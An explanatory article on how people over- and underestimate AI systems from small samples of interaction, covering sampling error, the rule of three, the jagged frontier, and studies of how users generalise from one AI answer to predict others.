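# How people misjudge AI capability from small samples of interaction

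## What a handful of interactions can show

People mostly learn what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do by trying it. Someone asks a chatbot a few questions on a subject they know, or a company runs a short pilot, and they form an opinion of the whole system. People and organisations use these opinions to decide what work to hand over, how closely to check the results and whether to buy the system. The opinions are often too high or too low, so people trust systems with tasks the systems fail at, or turn down help that would have been better than their own work. Researchers study the problem using statistics, the psychology of judgement and, in recent years, experiments with large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

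People were overestimating programs after short conversations as early as the 1960s. Between 1964 and 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, which IEEE Spectrum counts as the first chatbot in *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot*. ELIZA looked for a keyword in what the user typed and rearranged the sentence by a fixed rule, so a remark beginning "I am" could come back as a question beginning "How long have you been". Weizenbaum pointed out in *ELIZA* (1966) that users credited their partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning ability, all of which were their own contribution to the conversation. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he recalled his surprise that "extremely short exposures" to so simple a program could have this effect on normal people. This is the first known case of users crediting a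 program with abilities it lacked, though Weizenbaum was describing what he saw rather than reporting an experiment.

People judge an AI system from a few answers in two steps, which they rarely keep apart. The first is estimation, in which they use those answers to work out how often the system succeeds on the kind of task they have seen. The second is transfer, in which they apply that estimate to tasks they have not seen. Suppose a teacher watches a chatbot solve nine out of ten algebra problems. The teacher might estimate that its success rate, the share of attempts on a defined set of tasks that are correct, is about 90% on problems like these. Concluding that it can probably handle geometry too would be transfer. Statisticians have good tools for estimation and much weaker ones for transfer.

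### Estimating a success rate

The best single guess from nine successes in ten problems is a 90% success rate, but another ten problems might have gone differently. Sampling error is the chance difference between the observed success rate and the true one when few cases were seen. The range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the teacher's result shows how large this error can be.

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and that attempts do not affect one another. The chance of nine or more successes in ten is then 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰, which is about 2.5% when *p* = 55.5%. A lower true rate would make a result as good as the teacher's even less likely. A system with a true rate of 99.7% would get nine or fewer right about 2.5% of the time, and a higher rate would make even one mistake less likely. The range from 55.5% to 99.7% is the exact 95% confidence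 interval. Intervals built this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. The teacher's ten problems are therefore consistent both with a system that fails on nearly half of such problems and with one that fails on about three in a thousand.

Comparisons between systems are even less reliable. If one system has a true success rate of 90% and another has 80%, and each is given ten tasks, the worse system will do at least as well as the better one about 38% of the time.

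Even someone who has used a system 20 times without seeing a mistake cannot rule out that it fails about one time in seven. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* attempts without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that still fits the record at the 95% level, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 14% for 20 attempts. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) presents this formula for doctors testing a new treatment on a few patients.

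The rule of three is a shortcut for estimating the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p*, which is close to 3/*n* after *n* attempts without a failure. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3.

| Attempts, none of them a failure | Exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
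| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The shortcut is poor for the shortest records but very good from about 30 attempts on, the same threshold that Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They were addressing surgeons who claimed zero deaths or even zero complications for the then new keyhole operations. They reminded these surgeons that a complication missing from one series of patients may still occur in the next.

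The same formula applies to pessimistic conclusions. If a user's first three requests all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 63%. After a single failure, it could be as high as 95%.

Small samples can settle crude questions. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, doctors can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Similarly, a handful of attempts without a failure is enough to show that an AI system is not mostly useless. It is not enough to show that the system is nearly perfect, which is usually what people need to know before they stop checking its work.

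Splitting the record by task raises the upper bound on the failure rate, because fewer attempts count toward each bound. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that when drug-safety specialists apply the rule of three to a subgroup, such as one sex or age band, they count only the patients in that subgroup. Similarly, if only four of the 20 clean attempts involved reading a table, the upper bound on the failure rate for reading tables is 53%.

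Training in statistics does not protect people from trusting small samples too much. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported this finding in *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971). They asked people at meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Group and the American Psychological Association to imagine that an experiment on 20 subjects had confirmed their theory with a statistically significant result (*z* = 2.23, where *z* measures how far a result lies from "no effect" in units of its expected chance variation). They then asked how likely a test of ten more subjects would be to give a significant result by itself, on a one-tailed test.

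The respondents' median estimate of the chance that the second experiment would succeed was 85%, but a rough calculation puts the chance below 50%. If the true effect is exactly as large as the first experiment suggested, using 10 subjects instead of 20 shrinks the expected *z* by a factor of √2, from 2.23 to about 1.58. The test requires 1.645, so the second experiment would succeed about 47% of the time. The paper's title, "Belief in the Law of Small Numbers", is a joke on the law of large numbers, by which large random samples closely resemble the population they come from, because the respondents expected the same of a sample of ten.

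Tversky and Kahneman studied only two small groups, but later work with better controls supports their findings. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) asked participants about coin flips and gave them incentives to answer accurately. Participants overestimated how often a short run of flips would split evenly, and underestimated how close large samples come to the true proportion. If people judge AI systems the same way, they will read too much into ten attempts of their own and give too little weight to a test with a thousand questions.

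### How samples come to be selected

The figures above apply only if the attempts were drawn at random from the tasks in question, which is seldom the case. A selected sample is a set of outputs that is unrepresentative because of how it was chosen, and adding more outputs chosen the same way does not make it representative.

Users choose much of their own sample, since they write the prompts. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students at one university use Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to look up a cooking ingredient and plan a city visit. Nearly all had a strategy for writing prompts, but the strategies conflicted. Some included as much detail as possible, while others kept prompts short because they believed the system misses details in longer ones. They had picked up these habits by trial and error, from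 friends and from social media, and nobody mentioned Microsoft's own guidance. The study can establish that such beliefs exist, but it is too small to show much about how common they are. Its findings do suggest why two people can use the same product for a month and get different success rates, each accurate for that person's way of prompting.

People also choose which outputs to share, and they favor the unusual ones. If a system answers a million questions a day and gets one in a thousand wrong, it makes a thousand mistakes daily, and the funniest few can reach more people than all the correct answers together. Impressive outputs are selected in the same way. A system that succeeds on one attempt in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and the person who posts a success can leave out the failures. Viewers of either post learn that the system can produce such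 an output, but almost nothing about how often it does.

People can also hold on to a judgement about an AI system after it has been replaced. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web app for practising three chess endgames, each with a checkmate in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but most of the time they filled it with impossible positions, such as one with White to move and Black already in check. A reader might well remember this failure for years. Mineault and colleagues warn in a footnote that the fault may be gone by the time anyone reads about it, and all three models already had successors when the paper appeared in August 2026.

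Users often have no way to notice such a change because, according to Seymour and colleagues, apps with a built-in chatbot tend to hide which model and version they run on. Their participants commonly believed that the same question would get the same answer later as long as Copilot's sources had not changed, a belief that doesn't account for a new model being introduced under the old name.

### Carrying the estimate over to other tasks

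Suppose someone avoids all of these problems and has a large, fair sample of a system's work on algebra. The confidence interval is narrow, but it applies only to algebra. No formula for sampling error covers geometry, because the population sampled contained no geometry problems. Predicting performance on geometry requires knowing whether skill at one task goes with skill at the other, and most people judge this from their experience of other people. For example, a person who writes a good legal memo can usually count the paragraphs in it, so they may expect the same of an AI system.

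Tasks that look equally hard to people, even within one workflow, can fall on opposite sides of the boundary of AI ability, so that AI help improves the work on one and worsens it on the other. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with management consultants, calls this uneven boundary the jagged frontier.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model in which tasks lie along a line. The AI system has the right answer at scattered points and interpolates between them. Because the true answer changes unpredictably along the line, the expected squared error for a task at distance *a* from the known point on its left and *b* from the one on its right is *ab*/(*a* + *b*). The error is zero at the known points, largest in the middle of a gap, and greater in longer gaps. Users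 see an overall quality score but not where the known points are, so ten good answers close to one point reveal little about a task slightly further along.

Gans also shows why average scores can make a system look better than it seems in use. Suppose a bridge has equal numbers of safe 2-metre spans and sagging 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pillars improves the bridge by cutting the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Similarly, a model can improve and still keep surprising its users.

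This result is theoretical, and the arithmetic assumes that tasks fall evenly along the line. Real users choose which tasks to give the system, so once they know where the short spans are, they can keep to tasks that fall within them. In Gans's model, this knowledge can make a system worth using when the user should otherwise refuse it. But learning where the short spans are takes a long time when tasks differ in many ways at once.

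Uneven abilities don't by themselves make a tool hard to judge. Calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and useless for everything else, but *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) points out that people rely on them without hesitation because they behave as people expect. It is harder to guess what a chatbot can and can't do. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) proposes replacing trial and error with measurement, by profiling a system's cognitive abilities and matching the profile to the demands of a given job. Such a method still has to account for the fact that real work is typically more complex and varied than test questions.

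### Capability, reliability and reliance

Even for a single kind of task, "can it do this?" can be a question about capability or about reliability. Capability is what a system can do at its best, given good prompts, tools and enough attempts. Reliability is how often it succeeds under ordinary use. One success proves that a system is capable of the task, but it takes a long record of attempts to establish how reliable it is.

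Anthropic's model Mythos could do long tasks, but not reliably. According to figures in Mineault et al., it completed half of the software tasks that would take a person up to 16 hours. For it to succeed 80% of the time, the tasks had to be about a fifth as long, or roughly three hours. Someone who watched it finish a two-day job would be right about what it could do, but badly wrong to give it another without checking the result. Between GPT-4 and Mythos, the length of task that models complete half the time grew 240-fold, but the ratio between the 80% length and the 50% length stayed about the same.

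In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers and databases. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently over five runs. A combined reliability score, designed to be independent of accuracy, rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases. The evidence comes from two benchmarks, one with just 26 tasks, so it is uncertain how far reliability lags behind accuracy on other work.

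Users can ask a system how sure it is, but the usefulness of its answer depends partly on calibration, the agreement between how confident someone is and how often they turn out to be right. The term applies both to a person's confidence in an AI system and to the system's confidence in itself. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. But even a well-calibrated model may not help users decide which answers to check. If a model gives 80% confidence to every answer and gets 80% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, yet its stated confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Recent models had generally become better at separating the two on one benchmark, but not noticeably on the other.

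Users who are poorly calibrated about an AI system's abilities make two kinds of mistake. Over-reliance is using or accepting the system's output when it is wrong or worse than the alternative, while under-reliance is rejecting output that is right or better than the alternative. The same person can make both mistakes, delegating a task the system fails at and doing by hand one it excels at.

How many trials are enough depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. If a person reviews every output, a few dozen trials may be a reasonable start. An organisation that wants to be 95% sure that an unattended agent fails on fewer than one task in a hundred needs to see it complete about 300 tasks in a row without a failure,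 chosen at random from the work it will do.

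## How people predict one answer from another

Someone who sees a chatbot solve algebra problems and then trusts it with geometry is following a rule, though few people could state theirs. The human generalisation function is the rule people use to update their belief that a system will answer one question after seeing it answer another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) introduced the term in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* and ran a large survey to measure the function. They wanted to know whether people's guesses lead them to use language models for the questions those models get right. If not, a model could be better on every question and still do worse in practice.

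### Users choose the questions

Developers usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of question *x* in the test, and let *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) be 1 if model *f* answers it correctly and 0 if not. The model's score is the sum of *p*(*x*) × *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) over all questions. Because *p*(*x*) is the same for every model, if model A correctly answers every question that model B does, A cannot score lower than B.

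Users give a model the work they think it can do, so Vafa and colleagues replace *p*(*x*) with *h*(*x*|*f*), the share of question *x* among those that people give to model *f*. The model then affects its score through both its answers and the questions people trust it with.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. A narrow model answers every arithmetic question correctly and fails at everything else. A broad model answers every question on arithmetic and multivariable calculus correctly but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn before multivariable calculus. Users realise that the narrow model can only do arithmetic and give it nothing else, so it scores 100%. They wrongly conclude that the broad model can do all three kinds of mathematics. If they give it equal numbers of each kind of question, it scores about 67%, even though it does at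 least as well as the narrow model on every question.

Whether users of the broad model are worse off depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose they have 100 questions of each kind. The narrow model gives them 100 right answers and leaves 200 questions for them to handle some other way. The broad model gives them 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a right answer has a benefit of 1 and a wrong one does harm *c*, the narrow model is worth 100 and the broad one 200 − 100*c*. The broad model is therefore worse only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

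Such a reversal is possible for almost any pair of models in which one is at least as good as the other on every question. It requires only that the better model fails at least one question and the weaker model gets at least one right. In the proof, people give the better model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it can answer, so the scores are 0% and 100%. Nobody would deliberately choose questions this way. The proof shows that benchmark rankings need not hold in use, but finding out whether they do requires data on how people form their beliefs.

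### What one answer does to people's beliefs

Vafa and colleagues recruited English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and gave a new estimate for the first. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions, and the survey never named the model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks. MMLU covers school and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard contains tasks meant to be difficult for language models.

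In a pilot with random pairs, most answers did not change people's estimates. This is often sensible, since a correct answer about a television sitcom is hardly evidence about arithmetic, but it meant that a survey of random pairs would record few changes. The researchers therefore ran the survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and took most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its predictions.

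The final dataset has 18,972 examples, including 492 test pairs for which the researchers pooled the answers of at least eight people. The researchers deliberately looked for pairs that change beliefs. This makes the dataset useful for studying how people generalise, but the share of changed beliefs in it can't be used to estimate how often they do so.

Wrong answers appear to change people's beliefs more often than right ones. Across 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average 0.46 chance of a change after a wrong answer to the earlier question and 0.32 after a right one. The survey responses themselves show the same pattern.

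Reacting more to failures than to successes isn't necessarily a bias. Suppose someone thinks a model has an 80% chance of answering correctly, and is as sure of this as if they had seen it get eight out of ten answers right. Another right answer should raise their estimate to 9/11, or about 82%, while a wrong one should lower it to 8/11, or about 73%. People who expect success learn more from a failure, and they are more likely to bother revising an estimate by seven points than by two.

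Some respondents explained their estimates, and they had quite different ideas of how a language model works. One wrote, "This question is just math, it should know". Another assumed the model would do badly on anything a person could look up online, while a third imagined a database of questions it had already answered. Several seem to have judged by how easy the questions looked to them.

Even so, their reactions were fairly predictable. BERT reached an AUC of 0.81 on the test pairs, meaning that given one pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, it would rate the first as likelier to change beliefs 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple rule that used only whether the earlier answer was correct reached 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. The rest of BERT's advantage must come from the wording of the questions, so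 people share some sense of which questions go together.

The figure of 0.81 is probably too high for ordinary pairs. Vafa and colleagues took two thirds of the test pairs from the 1% that their system had rated most likely to change beliefs and the rest from the 1% it had rated least likely, and extremes are easier to tell apart. GPT-4 scored only 0.64, which they take as a sign that larger models may lose some of the information needed to predict people's reactions. But they trained BERT on 18,480 examples and gave GPT-4 only ten in its prompt, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

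### Why GPT-4 came last when mistakes were costly

The researchers went on to compare people's predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. Let *b* be a person's belief, after seeing one earlier answer, that the model will get the next question right. Let *y* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The weighted accuracy of that belief is

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*).

A person who is 70% confident that the model will be right adds 0.7 to the total if it is right and 0.3*α* if it is wrong, where *α* sets how much doubt about wrong answers counts relative to confidence in right ones. Vafa and colleagues divide the total by the highest total possible for that model, so that scores lie between 0 and 1.

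Each value of *α* corresponds to a deployment threshold, the confidence a person needs before using the model. If a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one costs *α*, using the model pays when *b* is at least *α*(1 − *b*), which means that *b* must be at least *α*/(1 + *α*). The threshold is 50% when *α* = 1 and 99% when *α* = 99. Four of the eight models scored as follows:

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
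|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable model in the test, scored highest of the eight at 50% and lowest at 99%. Alpaca 7B, one of the smallest, scored lowest at 50% and highest at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence, leading them to use the models too widely when mistakes have serious consequences. In one of their examples, Llama-2 70B kept track of football players swapping positions in one puzzle but failed an almost identical one. Seeing it solve the first puzzle had made people more confident that it would solve the second.

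The differences at 99% are small. All eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392, and each is based on a sample of 500 question pairs and reported without a margin of error. If GPT-4 got 150 of the 500 questions wrong, and people's beliefs about those questions typically lay 10 percentage points from their average, chance alone would typically move its score by about 0.008, more than half the gap between it and Alpaca. The reversal also appears only at very high thresholds. GPT-4 still led at 90%, and on a second measure, cross-entropy, it was the best of the eight at 95% and the worst at 99%.

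The 99% score also probably doesn't measure the harm people would suffer. With *α* = 99, wrong answers carry nearly all the weight, so the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions the model gets wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 therefore means that people were, on average, about 62% confident it would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. For Alpaca the figure is about 61%. A user who needed to be 99% sure would not give the model a question at either level of confidence.

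Dividing by the highest possible total also removes most of the credit a model should get for making fewer mistakes. For example, a strong model might fail 20 questions in 100 and a weak one 60, with people 62% confident in the strong model on the questions it fails and 61% confident in the weak one on those it fails. The strong model would then get the lower score at 99%. But if people used each model with a probability equal to their confidence, they would accept about 12 wrong answers from the strong model and 37 from the weak one.

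The researchers used BERT to simulate what people would believe after each answer, and no survey respondent judged GPT-4 or Alpaca by name. The simulated beliefs differ between models only because some models get more of the earlier questions right. Simulated trust was therefore higher for GPT-4, including on some questions it got wrong. Real users would probably generalise in a similar way, but they also know a product's reputation, notice how fluently it writes and see many answers. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that they studied reactions to a single answer and fitted one average rule to people who may generalise differently. Their data are good evidence that people generalise in a shared and partly predictable way, but weak evidence that better models do worse when the stakes are high.

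### Why the same habit works better for people

People may generalise about language models much as they do about one another. Rambachan says in MIT's news article *Large language models don’t behave like people* (2024) that this fails because the models lack human patterns of expertise. The article reports that participants predicted other people's answers well but the models' answers much worse.

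That comparison comes from a small side experiment with 585 samples from two tasks, high-school chemistry and logic puzzles. When participants were confident that an answer would be right, or expected it to be wrong, they were correct more often if a person had given the answer. They knew that the answers came from either people or AI systems, but not which, so attitudes to AI can't easily explain the difference. The result fits the idea that one human answer reveals more about the next than one AI answer does, but two tasks are too few to show that this holds generally.

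Vafa and Mullainathan, with two other researchers, later offered a possible explanation for this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025). They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the poems wrong. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every misunderstanding a person is likely to have. The same questions are a valid test of a language model only if it misunderstands concepts in the same ways as people do.

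Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. They also misjudged whether an example fitted the concept a little over a quarter of the time (reported as 0.55, on a scale where 1 is chance). GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme.

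The argument may overestimate people, since students also recite definitions they can't use. But models can fail at variations that a person would handle easily. *Large Language Models* (2024), which discusses the use of these models in economic research, cites a model that could reliably calculate (9/5)*x* + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)*x* + 31. A teacher who saw a student do one of these calculations would be right to expect that the student could do the other.

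### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

All eight models in the 2024 comparison are now obsolete, so their ranking can't be applied to current models. No direct replication with models from 2025 or 2026 has turned up. The findings on how people revise their beliefs may have lasted better because the survey asked about an unnamed model, but people have since had much more practice with chatbots. A new comparison would need hard questions, because high-stakes scores are calculated from wrong answers, and a model that gets nearly everything right gives few of them.

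In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 Americans work with a simulated AI assistant on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on images. Participants did ten rounds of each task in varying order. In each round they chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

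Participants' impressions carried over from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational, arguing that a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task. That standard seems too strict, because success at one task is some evidence that a system is good in general, and participants could not have known that the simulation's success rates were set separately for each task.

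The experiment also supports an assumption behind the 2024 framework, that beliefs determine what people delegate. Participants who thought the assistant more accurate were more likely to let it answer. But participants who were more confident in their own ability delegated less, even when they rated the assistant just as highly.

Within each task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but on average by only about half the amount required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that 67.3% of estimates did not change at all after an answer, while the rest changed by nearly the full Bayesian amount.

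Most random pairs in the 2024 survey also left beliefs unchanged, but those questions were often unrelated. Here the next question was of the same kind, so the answer was clearly relevant. People may have ignored it or changed their minds too little to report, and the data don't show which. The further an answer was from what someone expected, the more likely they were to revise their estimate, which may also be why wrong answers had more effect in the 2024 survey.

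People can learn to predict a model's failures better, at least for questions like those they have studied. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught 20 people where GPT-3.5 was strong and weak. After the lesson, 18 of them were better at predicting when it would fail. The participants were doctoral students and their friends. They saw the same questions before and after the lesson, so practice may explain part of the gain.

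The lesson raised prediction accuracy from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics but lowered it from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think participants matched questions in the last two subjects to descriptions that did not really apply to them. Users who have a list of known weaknesses must still decide which questions it covers, and they can make mistakes in doing so.

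Trying a few examples of each new kind of task is safer than inferring the result from a related one. In the calculus example, three single-variable problems would have been enough to reveal the gap, because the broad model would have failed all of them. A model that was right 95% of the time would fail all three only once in 8,000 attempts.

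## How people read AI errors on easy and hard tasks

Wrong answers change people's beliefs about a language model more than right ones do, and some wrong answers have a larger effect than others. If a chatbot fails a university exam problem, most people won't think much less of it. If it miscounts the letters in a short word, they may wonder whether it can do anything properly. That inference may be unreliable for a machine, though it would be sensible for an adult who made the same mistake.

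People assume that what is hard, easy or similar for people is also hard, easy or similar for an AI system. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call this human projection in *Human Learning about AI*. The two economists tested the idea with school mathematics problems and a chatbot that gives parenting advice.

### Why an easy mistake looks worse

People seem to judge one another using what Dreyfuss and Raux call the ability model. In this model, each person has one level of ability in a field such as mathematics, and each task has one level of difficulty. Success is more likely when ability is higher or the task is easier. School test designers make similar assumptions when they use item response theory to estimate a pupil's ability from a set of answers.

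Suppose an agent, which could be a person or a machine, is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent passes 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. A weak agent passes 70% and 20%. Strong agents therefore fail 5% of easy tasks, while weak ones fail 30%, six times as often. If the agent fails an easy task, the odds that it is strong drop from 1:1 to 1:6, or a probability of about 14%. On hard tasks the failure rates are 40% and 80%, so a failure lowers the odds only to 1:2, or about 33%.

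The observer can then estimate the AI's chance of success on the next hard task. After a failure on an easy task, for example, it is 0.14 × 60% + 0.86 × 20%, or about 26%.

| What the observer has seen | Chance that the agent is strong | Predicted success on another hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 40% |
| A failure on an easy task | 14% | 26% |
| A failure on a hard task | 33% | 33% |
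| A success on an easy task | 58% | 43% |
| A success on a hard task | 75% | 50% |

Strong agents almost never fail easy tasks, so failing one is strong evidence that an agent is weak. Failing a hard task is weaker evidence, because strong and weak agents both often fail those. Passing a hard task is better evidence of strength than passing an easy one, because mostly strong agents pass hard tasks, while both kinds usually pass easy ones.

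The general condition is that, as tasks get harder, the ratio of a strong agent's success rate to a weak agent's rises, and so does the ratio of their failure rates. In this example, the success ratio rises from 95/70 (about 1.4) to 60/20 (3), and the failure ratio rises from 5/30 (about 0.17) to 40/80 (0.5). The paper prints the inequality for failures the other way round, which would reverse its conclusion about easy mistakes, but the standard formulas of item response theory behave as described here.

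This reasoning is sound as long as the observer knows which tasks the agent finds easy. With an AI system, the observer usually doesn't. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person imagines a task has for an AI as

*λδ*ᴴ + (1 − *λ*)*δ*ᴬ,

where *δ*ᴴ is the task's difficulty for people, *δ*ᴬ is its real difficulty for the AI, and *λ* is the degree of projection, between 0 and 1. They derive the formula by assuming that people have a vague impression of what the AI finds hard and combine it with what they know about people. The vaguer the impression, the closer *λ* is to 1.

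If a task's difficulty for humans has no effect on the AI's performance, a strong system passes 77.5% of all tasks and a weak one 45%, the averages of the earlier figures. Any failure should then lower the chance that the system is strong to 29%, and any success should raise it to 63%. An observer who assumes that the AI struggles with the same tasks as humans will instead lower it to 14% after a failure on an easy task and raise it to 75% after a success on a hard one. This assumption can therefore make people trust a system too little or too much, depending on which answer they happen to see.

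### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

To test whether people do this, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong in an online test. They then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5.

ChatGPT answered 82% of the problems correctly, compared with 67% for people. People answered about 95% of the easiest tenth correctly and 21% of the hardest tenth. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so knowing how hard a problem was for people was almost no help in predicting whether ChatGPT would get it wrong.

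The researchers asked 911 participants to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved a problem correctly, and another 222 to do the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants tried each problem themselves first, and they earned more for accurate predictions. On average, they expected ChatGPT to succeed about 90% of the time on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, while those predicting for a person expected 85% and 30%. How hard a problem was for people affected predictions about ChatGPT about half as much as predictions about people, but it should have hardly affected predictions about ChatGPT at all. Participants overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

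Their predictions explained 39% of the variation in human performance but only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's. Part of this gap arises because the researchers compared predictions about people with an average of about 40 answers per problem, but predictions about ChatGPT with a single attempt, which depends more on luck.

In the second half of the experiment, each participant estimated the chance of success on one hard problem, saw the result on a different problem, and then gave a new estimate for the first. The problem they saw was either very easy or very hard for people. The fitted slopes imply that success on a hard problem raised estimates of ChatGPT by about 13 percentage points more than success on an easy one did, and that failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one did.

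Both results fit the ability model, but the effect for failures is fairly small. The same slopes for human test-takers give 16 and 11 points. One explanation Dreyfuss and Raux consider is that people also generalise directly between similar tasks. The problem participants had to predict was always hard, so a failure on an easy problem may have seemed less relevant to it, which would partly hide how much the failure lowered their estimate of ability.

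It is less clear that the participants were making a mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias, because human difficulty is a natural starting point for someone who knows little about a system. A user who ignored it and learned about each task separately might take longer to find out that the system is useful.

Human difficulty also predicts some systems' performance better than others'. On the same 414 problems, the success rate of Google's Bard fell by about three percentage points for every ten-point rise in human difficulty. GPT-4's fell by about one point, but it got roughly 95% of the problems right, so there were few errors for human difficulty to predict. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty when reasoning about content* (2025) reports a resemblance between people and AI in content moderation, which involves deciding which posts a platform should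 remove. Projection does harm only where tasks differ in difficulty for people and AI, and users can't tell where that is from a few answers.

### Using AI for everything or nothing

If people believe an AI has a single level of ability, they should find it hard to divide work sensibly between humans and the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux show this with a model of a manager who has easy and hard tasks and knows how well people do both. The manager assumes that tasks that are harder for people are always harder for the AI too, and sees the AI's results only on the tasks it is given.

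Suppose the AI is better than people at the hard tasks and worse at the easy ones, and the manager starts by giving it only the hard ones. If it does well, the manager concludes that it has more ability than people and must therefore be better at the easy tasks too, so the manager hands those over as well. If it does badly, the manager gives all the tasks to people. In this model, using the AI for only some tasks can't last, even when it is the most profitable choice.

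The formal result uses a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the manager makes the best choice given their belief, and that belief is the one that best fits the results of the choice. Using the AI for nothing is always an equilibrium, because a manager who never tries it never sees evidence against a low opinion of it. Using it for everything is an equilibrium if its combined results on the two kinds of task suggest more ability than people have. The model predicts that as the technology improves, the manager will adopt it too late and then use it too widely.

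To test the prediction, the researchers gave participants 60 problems, 30 that people find easy and 30 that they find hard. People got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of each right. For each problem, participants chose a person or the AI to solve it, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. At the end, they decided who should do ten more problems of each kind.

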